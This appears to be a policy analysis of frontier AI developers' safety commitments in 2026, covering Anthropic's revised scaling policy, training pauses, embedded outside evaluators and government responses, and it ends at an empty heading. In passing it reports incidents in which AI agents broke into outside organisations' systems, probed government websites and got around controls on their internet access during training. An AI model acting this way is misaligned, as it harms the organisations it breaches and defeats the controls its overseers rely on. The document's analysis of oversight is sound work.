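Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company must describe the dangers of its public models, and of internal ones that pose significant extra risks, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic must also say so if it thinks the overall risk is high.

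The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to stop in some of these cases, whereas now it can continue if it explains why in a Risk Report. Outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. In April 2026 Anthropic also let the Trust request a review.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap replaced some of the old requirements with public goals. On 2 April, less than six weeks after publishing the Roadmap, Anthropic reported that it had achieved two of them by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for carrying them out. These are small steps compared with protecting model weights against state attackers, but outsiders can at least see whether Anthropic sets itself harder goals over time.

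Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match another company's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly more effective than its own, and if Anthropic could adopt something as good at a similar or lower cost. It didn't promise to delay a model while doing so. Rivals therefore have some influence over Anthropic's safeguards, but only if they publish enough about their own for Anthropic to judge the benefit and the cost.

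#### When Anthropic still has to wait

Two commitments to delay survive in version 3. Both apply only to highly capable models, which could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress. The effect depends on the competition:

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| **It has, or will soon have, such a model, and it's clear that no competitor will soon have one** | Delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
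| **Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safeguards** | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| **It has no clear lead, and at least one such competitor is careless** | Explain its decision in a Risk Report; it doesn't have to delay |
| **It can't tell how careful its competitors are, or whether it leads** | Use its judgement; it doesn't have to delay |

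Anthropic added in April that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but this is not a promise a rival can rely on.

A lead gives Anthropic a duty to be careful but also limits how long that duty lasts. If Anthropic were eight months ahead and needed a year to show that a model was safe, it would have to wait while the lead lasted, but could resume once a competitor had almost caught up, even with the safety work unfinished. A competitor that wanted Anthropic to keep waiting would need to adopt strong safeguards of its own and convince Anthropic that it had.

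Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on its definition of a highly capable model, which it has changed twice. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* explained that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools were only keeping overall progress steady. For example, if progress would have fallen by half without AI tools but continued at its previous pace with them, the tools would have doubled the rate of progress without triggering the commitments. Anthropic drew the line there because it wants to detect the start of a dramatic acceleration. It conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

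### The dispute over version 3

Anthropic gives three main reasons for the revision. First, its thresholds were much harder to measure than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might not be able to build some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

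Karnofsky adds that Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the higher thresholds within two years. He sees no realistic way to meet the old security requirements by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Like Anthropic, he argues that stopping alone would only let less careful companies take the lead. The old rule also created pressure to decide that a model had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had would have such serious consequences.

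On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet do all the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later version 3 removed the threshold. A critic could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had dropped a rule just as it was about to apply. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the revision for about a year, so it is less likely to have been a sudden reaction to one model. But he also says he was trying to avoid requirements that he expected to apply soon.

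Critics objected most strongly to how Anthropic had presented the old policy. One wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and that he should hold Anthropic to it. Others said people had made career decisions because of it. They argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can cancel a promise when keeping it becomes inconvenient.

Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of who had promised what to whom. He also said that a voluntary pause had never been one of his main goals for such policies. He wanted the policies to push companies to improve their safeguards and to give governments tested ideas for regulation.

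The published policies support the critics on an important point, because readers could think the commitment was binding without any private conversation with an employee. In May 2025 Anthropic was still calling its policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Karnofsky is right that the board could always change the policy. But his claim that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if rivals didn't make similar ones fits the 2024 exception much better than the narrow one of 2023. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2023 because of the policy had more reason to feel misled than someone who joined in 2025.

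In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi agreed that Anthropic had basically given up on hard commitments, but thought it better to break them openly now than silently later. He considered it especially important that Anthropic hadn't quietly changed the policy just before releasing a model.

Williams and Freund had mixed views of the revision. At first they disliked it, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, releasing such a model without adequate safeguards would have caused a scandal and perhaps led regulators to intervene. A pause would also have been a credible warning to everyone else. They doubt that a Risk Report admitting to high risk would have the same effect.

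Williams and Freund became more positive about Anthropic dropping its promise after comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper and later used the exception, which would have encouraged it to understate how much danger it was adding. Or it could have openly explained that it was dropping the promise and offered more transparency instead. Williams and Freund preferred the last option, but thought Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for its rivals, such as a minimum number of safety staff. They also argued that if the problem was that companies couldn't act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

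Both sides rely on guesses about what rivals would do. If other developers would have ignored a pause by Anthropic, Karnofsky's argument is strong. If even one large competitor would have joined it, or a government would have acted on the warning, then Anthropic gave up something valuable. Anthropic never paused under the old rule, so nobody can tell from this history which side is right.

### What rivals did next

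OpenAI and Google DeepMind added their conditions about rivals about a year before Anthropic dropped its promise in version 3, so version 3 can't have prompted those changes. The Future of Life Institute's finding that these two companies and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause therefore does little to confirm Williams and Freund's fear that other companies would use version 3 as an excuse. Google DeepMind had also described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, which resembles the approach Anthropic took a year later, so Anthropic may have been following its rivals as much as leading them.

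OpenAI has published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices comply with California and European Union law. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document, but both companies face the same laws, so the resemblance is weak evidence that either copied the other.

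The clearest sign of a race to the top would be a rival copying the parts of version 3 that expose a company to criticism. When Williams and Freund wrote about the revision in early 2026, no other frontier developer regularly explained its decisions to go ahead with models, including those it used only internally, so a competitor that began publishing such explanations would be following Anthropic's new example. If a rival instead cited version 3 while dropping its own promise to pause, and published nothing in return, that would confirm Williams and Freund's fear.

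## Case histories: announced pauses and delays in training

Anthropic dropped its written rule on pausing in February 2026, having never paused under it. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI both halted or delayed some of their training. They also proposed limits for the whole industry, which are easy to mistake for changes in what the companies themselves were doing.

| Date in 2026 | Change in the company's own training | Promise or proposal | Kind of step |
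|---|---|---|---|
| **4 June, Anthropic** | None announced | Major laboratories should slow down or pause | Conditional on others |
| **August, OpenAI** | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August | None for later pauses | Response to an incident |
| **August, Anthropic** | Paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks | None for later pauses | Probably a response to incidents |
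| **12 September, Anthropic** | None announced | Will accept embedded evaluators; industry and governments should govern the pace of AI | One-sided on evaluators, collective on pace |
| **September, OpenAI** | Paused training of its most capable models | Will resume only with more safeguards | Response to an incident |
| **30 November, Anthropic** | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Will wait 14 days before a new model helps build its successor | One-sided |
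| **30 November, OpenAI** | None announced | All developers should accept limits on superintelligence | Collective |

Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed.

### A conditional call and the August pauses

On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, which warned that within two years AI systems might design and train their own successors with less and less human help, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) summarises the report as a call for the world's major laboratories to temporarily slow down or pause.

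Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a blog critical of Anthropic, objects that the company would never have to keep a pledge that applied only if every rival did the same, because one of them would always refuse. Arithmetic partly supports this. If five rivals each had an 80 percent chance of agreeing, and decided independently, all five would agree only 33 percent of the time. Their decisions wouldn't be independent, since each would be more willing to stop if the others did. Even so, a rival can infer little about what Anthropic will do next month from a pledge with such a demanding condition.

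The pauses in August had more immediate causes. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deploying its latest models. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three organisations. On 31 August it said it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

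Each company had its own break-ins to deal with, which is a simpler explanation for Anthropic's pause than copying OpenAI, though copying is possible. The August pauses also gave rivals little to respond to. A rival that learned of OpenAI's pause on 18 August had ten days before the largest run went ahead, and neither company promised to stop again in similar circumstances.

### The September exchange

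Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. He committed Anthropic only to the first step. He wanted the industry to slow down, but he didn't say Anthropic would do so if others refused. In November, he wrote that he still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

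OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," as quoted in Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. He also promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right." Three days after the essay, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Only Altman made a commitment, and it covered outside scrutiny of OpenAI, not the company's pace of development.

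OpenAI did stop some training later that month. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got around controls on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume the training when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

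OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, described the same pause as time for "safety and security work, at a real competitive cost", and didn't mention an incident. The earlier reports make it much more likely that OpenAI stopped because its own controls had failed than in response to Amodei's call, and that it would have stopped whatever he had written. Someone who read only the 30 November description could mistake the pause for a response to him.

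### Embedded evaluators as a test of matching

Altman's promise on embedded evaluators is the best test in this history of whether one developer's pledge can change another's conduct. He made it explicitly in response to Amodei's promise, on the same day, and outsiders can see part of what each company did afterward.

METR was already examining Anthropic when both men made their promises. Tech Trenches dates that work from 12 August to 29 October. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the work began "well before and is separate from" the evaluators Anthropic had pledged to accept. The assessment therefore didn't result from the pledge, but it may have contributed to it, since a company that has already let METR see its data risks less by promising further access.

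Anthropic took its first step after the pledge on 18 September, when it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, a forecast rather than a promise. It also admitted that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

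Anthropic went further on 15 October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with a pilot involving four organisations, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with what is public about OpenAI's pilot, using details from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

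| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| **Time from promise to announcement** | 33 days | 65 days |
| **Who takes part** | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce; Apollo sends six people for four months |
| **Access** | Company hardware, office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Limited to agreed topics |
| **Main exclusions** | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages, according to one outside researcher |
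| **Publication** | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | Apollo will publish reports and can describe the limits on its work |

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. Apollo, one of the assessors, can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An unapproved engineer who was worried about a training run therefore couldn't explain the problem to Apollo until OpenAI was involved. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

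CNA reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, with only METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that OpenAI's pilot was welcome but did not meet Altman's commitment. After the essays of 30 November, he wrote that neither company was giving the full access it had promised, because both had intellectual property to protect.

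OpenAI matched the promise within a day, but it took about twice as long as Anthropic to act on it and gave its evaluators less access. This fits the pattern in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, where other players' pledges raised contributions by less than they raised expectations. But this is only one case, and the White House accord is another possible cause. Both companies signed it on 29 September, promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its pilot as a way of keeping that promise and didn't mention Altman's promise. The accord can't explain why Altman made his promise 17 days earlier, but it may explain why OpenAI went ahead with a programme and why the programme was narrower than he had said.

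#### What the evaluators could tell the public

METR's earlier *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives some idea of what outside access can reveal. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then. Rivals and regulators would have had little reason to suspect this from Anthropic's account alone.

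Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could show others how to go faster.

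His argument has some support from the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which learning about one another's capabilities makes teams more reckless. But a company could use the same argument to hide embarrassing facts. METR's right to say when Anthropic has redacted something important limits this danger, because readers can then know that a conclusion rests on evidence they can't see.

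The independence of the evaluators is another concern. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and CNA reports that both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers for its work, but developers give it access to their models, including free use. An evaluator that expects to need such access again has a reason to avoid conflict with developers, even if it would never change a finding.

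### The statements of 30 November

The two steps Anthropic announced on 30 November bind it to different degrees. The delay in pretraining was already under way when Amodei announced it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary. The 14-day wait is a new rule for future models that advance the frontier. Anthropic will wait two weeks after training such a model before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require a longer wait from every frontier developer.

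Neither step depends on what rivals do. This is a change from the June statement and from Anthropic's safety framework, whose commitments to delay apply only under certain competitive conditions. The 14-day wait is short enough for Anthropic to bear alone, which may be why it has no such condition.

OpenAI's statement the same day was mostly proposals. It suggested evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, and a rule requiring developers to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

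To measure capability, OpenAI wants to combine other evaluations with *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of roughly 8, and lower scores are better. Scores would be comparable only if developers tested their models on the same text and counted words in the same way. Perplexity could also miss abilities gained from reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

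OpenAI took one concrete step by publishing how its models' perplexity had changed over time, although it considered the figures commercially sensitive. It explained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. A company with the assurance payoffs described earlier would have this problem, and could start to solve it by publishing a measure of its own progress. However, readers can tell from the figures only how capable OpenAI's models are, and not whether it is showing restraint.

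OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. Tech Trenches points out that the proposal includes no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. Without a threshold, OpenAI could build more capable models for years and no one could say it had broken its word. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

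OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to have copied each other that day. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed shared capability thresholds on 22 November, and Mowshowitz had welcomed OpenAI's perplexity figures by 28 November. Anthropic had disclosed its delay in October. The companies may have chosen the date with each other in mind, but both had already settled much of the substance.

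### How much a six-week delay slows development

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead, and if Anthropic led by only one month, a rival would overtake it.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay in pretraining would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. His group thinks its model somewhat underestimates the effect.

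The figure is so low because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. A developer that starts pretraining 42 days late can spend that time improving its methods. If the better methods later save 39 days, the net delay is only three days. The company may still lose sales, since customers have to wait for the new model. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is describing the company's position in a race and Lifland is describing when AI becomes more dangerous.

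Lifland's estimate also doesn't cover everything Anthropic announced. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. That could slow progress more than the delay itself, because those researchers would no longer be improving the methods that make up for lost time.

The 14-day wait could eventually matter more than the six weeks. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait throughout the period when AI increasingly speeds up its own development, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The wait has a larger effect because it recurs, with each new model joining the research later, which delays the model it helps build.

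| Step | Estimated effect (median) |
|---|---|
| **One delay of six weeks in pretraining** | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| **A 14-day wait for every new frontier model** | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |

These estimates come from a model of events that have never happened, and they are very uncertain. Lifland also wants a much longer slowdown, so he may be inclined to find small steps inadequate. But the comparison between the two steps depends less on the exact numbers than on one step being repeated while the other happens only once. The repeated step is an experiment that can end at any time, so Anthropic hasn't promised to continue it for long.

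### A delay from a date nobody published

Outsiders can't measure a delay without knowing the original date. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November plan or will see the day pretraining begins, and that the company alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The objection is strong with regard to the delay's length. Amodei's words fit both a run moved from 20 November to 1 January, which would be exactly six weeks late, and one moved from 1 November to 31 January, which would be 13 weeks late.

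The evidence that Anthropic delayed something is better. Its October share prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and Tech Trenches accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk.

A true statement could still exaggerate the effect of the safety work. Suppose Arden, the hypothetical developer, planned to start on 16 November, but its chips were going to arrive three weeks late. It then announces that it has postponed the run to 4 January for safety reasons. The run starts seven weeks after the planned date, but the safety work accounts for only four of them:

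*7 weeks announced = 3 weeks it would have lost anyway + 4 weeks for safety*

An embedded evaluator could find out whether safety work caused most of the delay by checking a copy of the plan made before the decision, the chip delivery dates and the computer logs from the start of training. METR would not need to see the model's architecture, which is off limits to it. Anthropic treats information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive and might redact the dates, but METR could still report its finding. Before the next such delay, a developer could give an evaluator its planned start date and the security tests it intends to pass first. The evaluator could then confirm the length of the delay without publishing the plan.

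The 14-day wait is harder to check because it is short and most of the argument would be about the exemption for safety research. For example, engineers might use a new model to build a better tool for finding faults in training code. The tool could help them catch dangerous behaviour, but it would probably also make the next model more capable. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei says an evaluator could judge such cases, but does not say that anyone will record what the new model is used for or publish the record. A rival therefore has no good way to tell whether Anthropic is keeping the rule, and little reason to rely on it.

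### Developers that didn't slow down

In September, Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the process that worried Amodei. Google went on to release four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a collection of hostile reactions to Amodei's essay. Google said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents.

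These releases are weak evidence of how Google responded to Amodei's September essay. A model released in October has usually finished pretraining months earlier, so Google could have slowed its training in September and still released all four. Judging its response would require the start dates of its next training runs, which Google hasn't published. The releases do show that Google wasn't holding back its finished models, and that Anthropic's customers had new alternatives during the delay.

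Chinese developers also kept releasing models. Xiaomi, for example, published the weights of its MiMo-V2.6 models in September, after expanding its use of reinforcement learning. The same lag between training and release applies to them. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. A year-long pause could use up all of it, unless Chinese developers paused too. This helps explain why he was willing to accept a six-week delay at Anthropic while he still opposed a general pause.

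Anthropic was speeding up for most of 2026. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023. It also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models on 9 November. METR finished its work before the end of October, so its figures can't show whether the delay or the move of researchers to safety later slowed the company. But in September and October, rivals would have seen Anthropic asking everyone to slow down while its own progress was accelerating.

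### Anthropic's share price

Anthropic's shares, which had been trading since 19 November, rose about 7 percent on the morning of 30 November, according to Tech Trenches. The rise is not reliable evidence of whether investors expected the delay to cost the company money, because the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay, and other traders could buy ahead of them.

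Tech Trenches acknowledges that it can't tell how much of the rise came from the essay, but still concludes that the market didn't see six weeks as a cost. That doesn't follow. Leaving other news aside, the rise could have come about in either of these ways:

*+7 = +9 from index buying − 2 from the delay*

*+7 = +5 from index buying + 2 from the delay*

In the first case investors saw a cost, and in the second they approved. The share price is the same in both.

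Estimating the index effect from other companies that MSCI added on the same day would be difficult, because Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days, too few to establish how much they normally moved. The essay also contained other news that could have affected the price, including a hold on the general release of some models and a call for new laws. Investors who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay. Their reaction would have been easiest to isolate on 26 October, when Anthropic first disclosed the delay, but the shares weren't yet trading.

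## Case histories: what governments did after companies made commitments

Governments have responded to AI developers' pledges in four ways: building on them, accepting them in place of law, copying them into law and, in one case, punishing a company for refusing to give one up. Their choice has depended at least as much on who was in office as on what the companies promised. American companies made similar promises in 2023 and 2026, including tests for dangerous capabilities and checks by outsiders, but only the president in office in 2023 added legal duties.

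### Building on the 2023 pledges

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. It covered several of the subjects on which companies had made commitments that July.

| Subject of the pledge | What the order added |
|---|---|
| **Red-teaming (attacking models to find dangers)** | Developers of the largest models had to report the results to the government |
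| **Protecting model weights** | The same developers had to report how they protected them |
| **Marking AI-made content** | Officials had to write guidance on marking |

The order legally required developers to report but left most of the conduct to be reported voluntary, so a developer that had done little testing would have had little to report.

In the order, Biden also told officials to encourage other countries to support commitments like those the American companies had made, so its drafters clearly had the pledges in mind. But this is only weak evidence that the reporting duties came from the pledges, because the White House was already working on the order when it announced the pledges.

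President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. His administration wrote in its *2025 AI Action Plan* that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". The revocation removed the federal reporting duties that accompanied the companies' pledges, but it didn't release the companies from the pledges. If a statute had imposed those duties, Congress would have had to repeal it, which is much slower.

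### Accepting voluntary review

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a wider voluntary process, in which developers may give the government up to 30 days to examine a model's risks to national security before its public release (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

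Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier version on 21 May because he disliked the text and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. The earlier version was also described as voluntary collaboration, so he doesn't seem to have replaced a mandatory review with a voluntary one. O'Brien wrote that it wasn't immediately clear how the two versions differed. Some people in the industry had expected a review period longer than 30 days, so the first version may have asked for a longer one.

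Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos may have done more to bring about this order than any written pledge. Work on the policy followed the model's announcement in April, after which the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms. Officials would probably have worried about a model that good at finding software flaws even if Anthropic had released it to everyone, but by withholding it, Anthropic warned them while there was still time to respond.

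O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the new order important. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed it but said the administration had belatedly found it needed to redo something it had "hastily dismantled". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, liked the voluntary approach but worried about how much discretion the order gave the director of the National Security Agency over which models deserve scrutiny. He thought the government could use that discretion against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic.

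The government soon showed that it could also compel companies to restrict their models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. The government lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. A company deciding whether to volunteer a model for review therefore had to consider what might happen if it refused.

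### The White House accord

The six executives who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 promised that each company would have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
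2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside evaluators, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord has no deadlines and no penalties. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord also doesn't create a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Suppose Arden, the hypothetical developer, pays a consulting firm to spend a week reading its policies, while Brook lets specialists work in its offices for six months. Both could claim to have satisfied the third layer. The signatories could eventually rule out the weaker kind of review at their regular meetings, but only if they agree on standards that some of them don't already meet.

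Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". He also told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This is the clearest case of a government accepting a pledge in place of law, although the accord allows for a law later. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its statement that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This commits nobody to supporting a bill. But the signatories also called the controls critical to a safe future whether or not a law requires them, so they would find it awkward to argue later that such controls are impractical.

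Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the accord should give people more confidence in the technology. That is the kind of reassurance that reduced support for regulation in the survey experiments by Malhotra and colleagues. However, the timing of events in the Senate gives little support to the idea that the accord stopped a law:

- On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to speed up a bill that would require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI models. He asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better first, News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported.
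- Early on 29 September, hours before the signing, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that talks between the parties had stalled.
- On 1 October Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported that a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Warner.

The accord can't have caused Paul's objection, and it could have stalled the talks only if senators knew about it in advance. The objection to Warner's bill became public two days after the signing, so the accord might have encouraged it. But Republicans had been blocking or avoiding such bills for weeks, so the objector's own explanation would be much better evidence of the motive than the date.

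### From company policy to statute

The requirement to publish a safety framework is the best example of a government copying a pledge into law. California first considered a stronger requirement in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers of the largest models write and follow a safety protocol, build a way to shut their models down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it that summer, although all three had promised around the Seoul summit in May to withhold models they considered too risky. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

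Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, a year later, on 29 September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards they apply, how they protect unreleased model weights, how they use outside evaluators and who is responsible inside the company. Most of these subjects already appeared in the companies' own policies. By then the European Union had published a code of practice with a similar requirement. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

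| Text | Date | Who sees the framework | What the text requires if the risk is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's first policy** | 19 September 2023 | The public | Anthropic pauses training |
| **Seoul commitments** | May 2024 | The public | The company doesn't develop or release the model |
| **EU code of practice** | 10 July 2025 | EU officials; the public may get only a summary | The company doesn't go ahead until the risk is acceptable |
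| **California's SB 53** | 29 September 2025 | The public | The company follows its own framework |

In all four texts, the company writes the framework and sets its own thresholds. This is unusual for a safety law. Legislators who regulate factory emissions, for example, normally set the limit themselves or tell an agency to do so. This similarity is therefore better evidence of copying than a common interest in testing or security, which any lawmaker might have had. Companies probably weren't the only source, since METR had also promoted such policies and officials may have carried the idea from Seoul to Europe.

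Newsom's veto also helps explain why California settled for a law about transparency. Another reason, Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as ways to collect evidence for better laws.

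SB 53 improves on voluntary frameworks by requiring a company that makes a significant change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often changed their voluntary policies without explanation. The law does not, however, require a company to keep a promise to stop training. It had been in force for almost eight weeks when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026.

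The companies that had signed pledges disagreed about what should follow. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposes strict state rules on AI. He later signed the White House accord for OpenAI. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The two companies' political activities differed more than one would expect from their safety frameworks alone.

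### The Defense Department dispute

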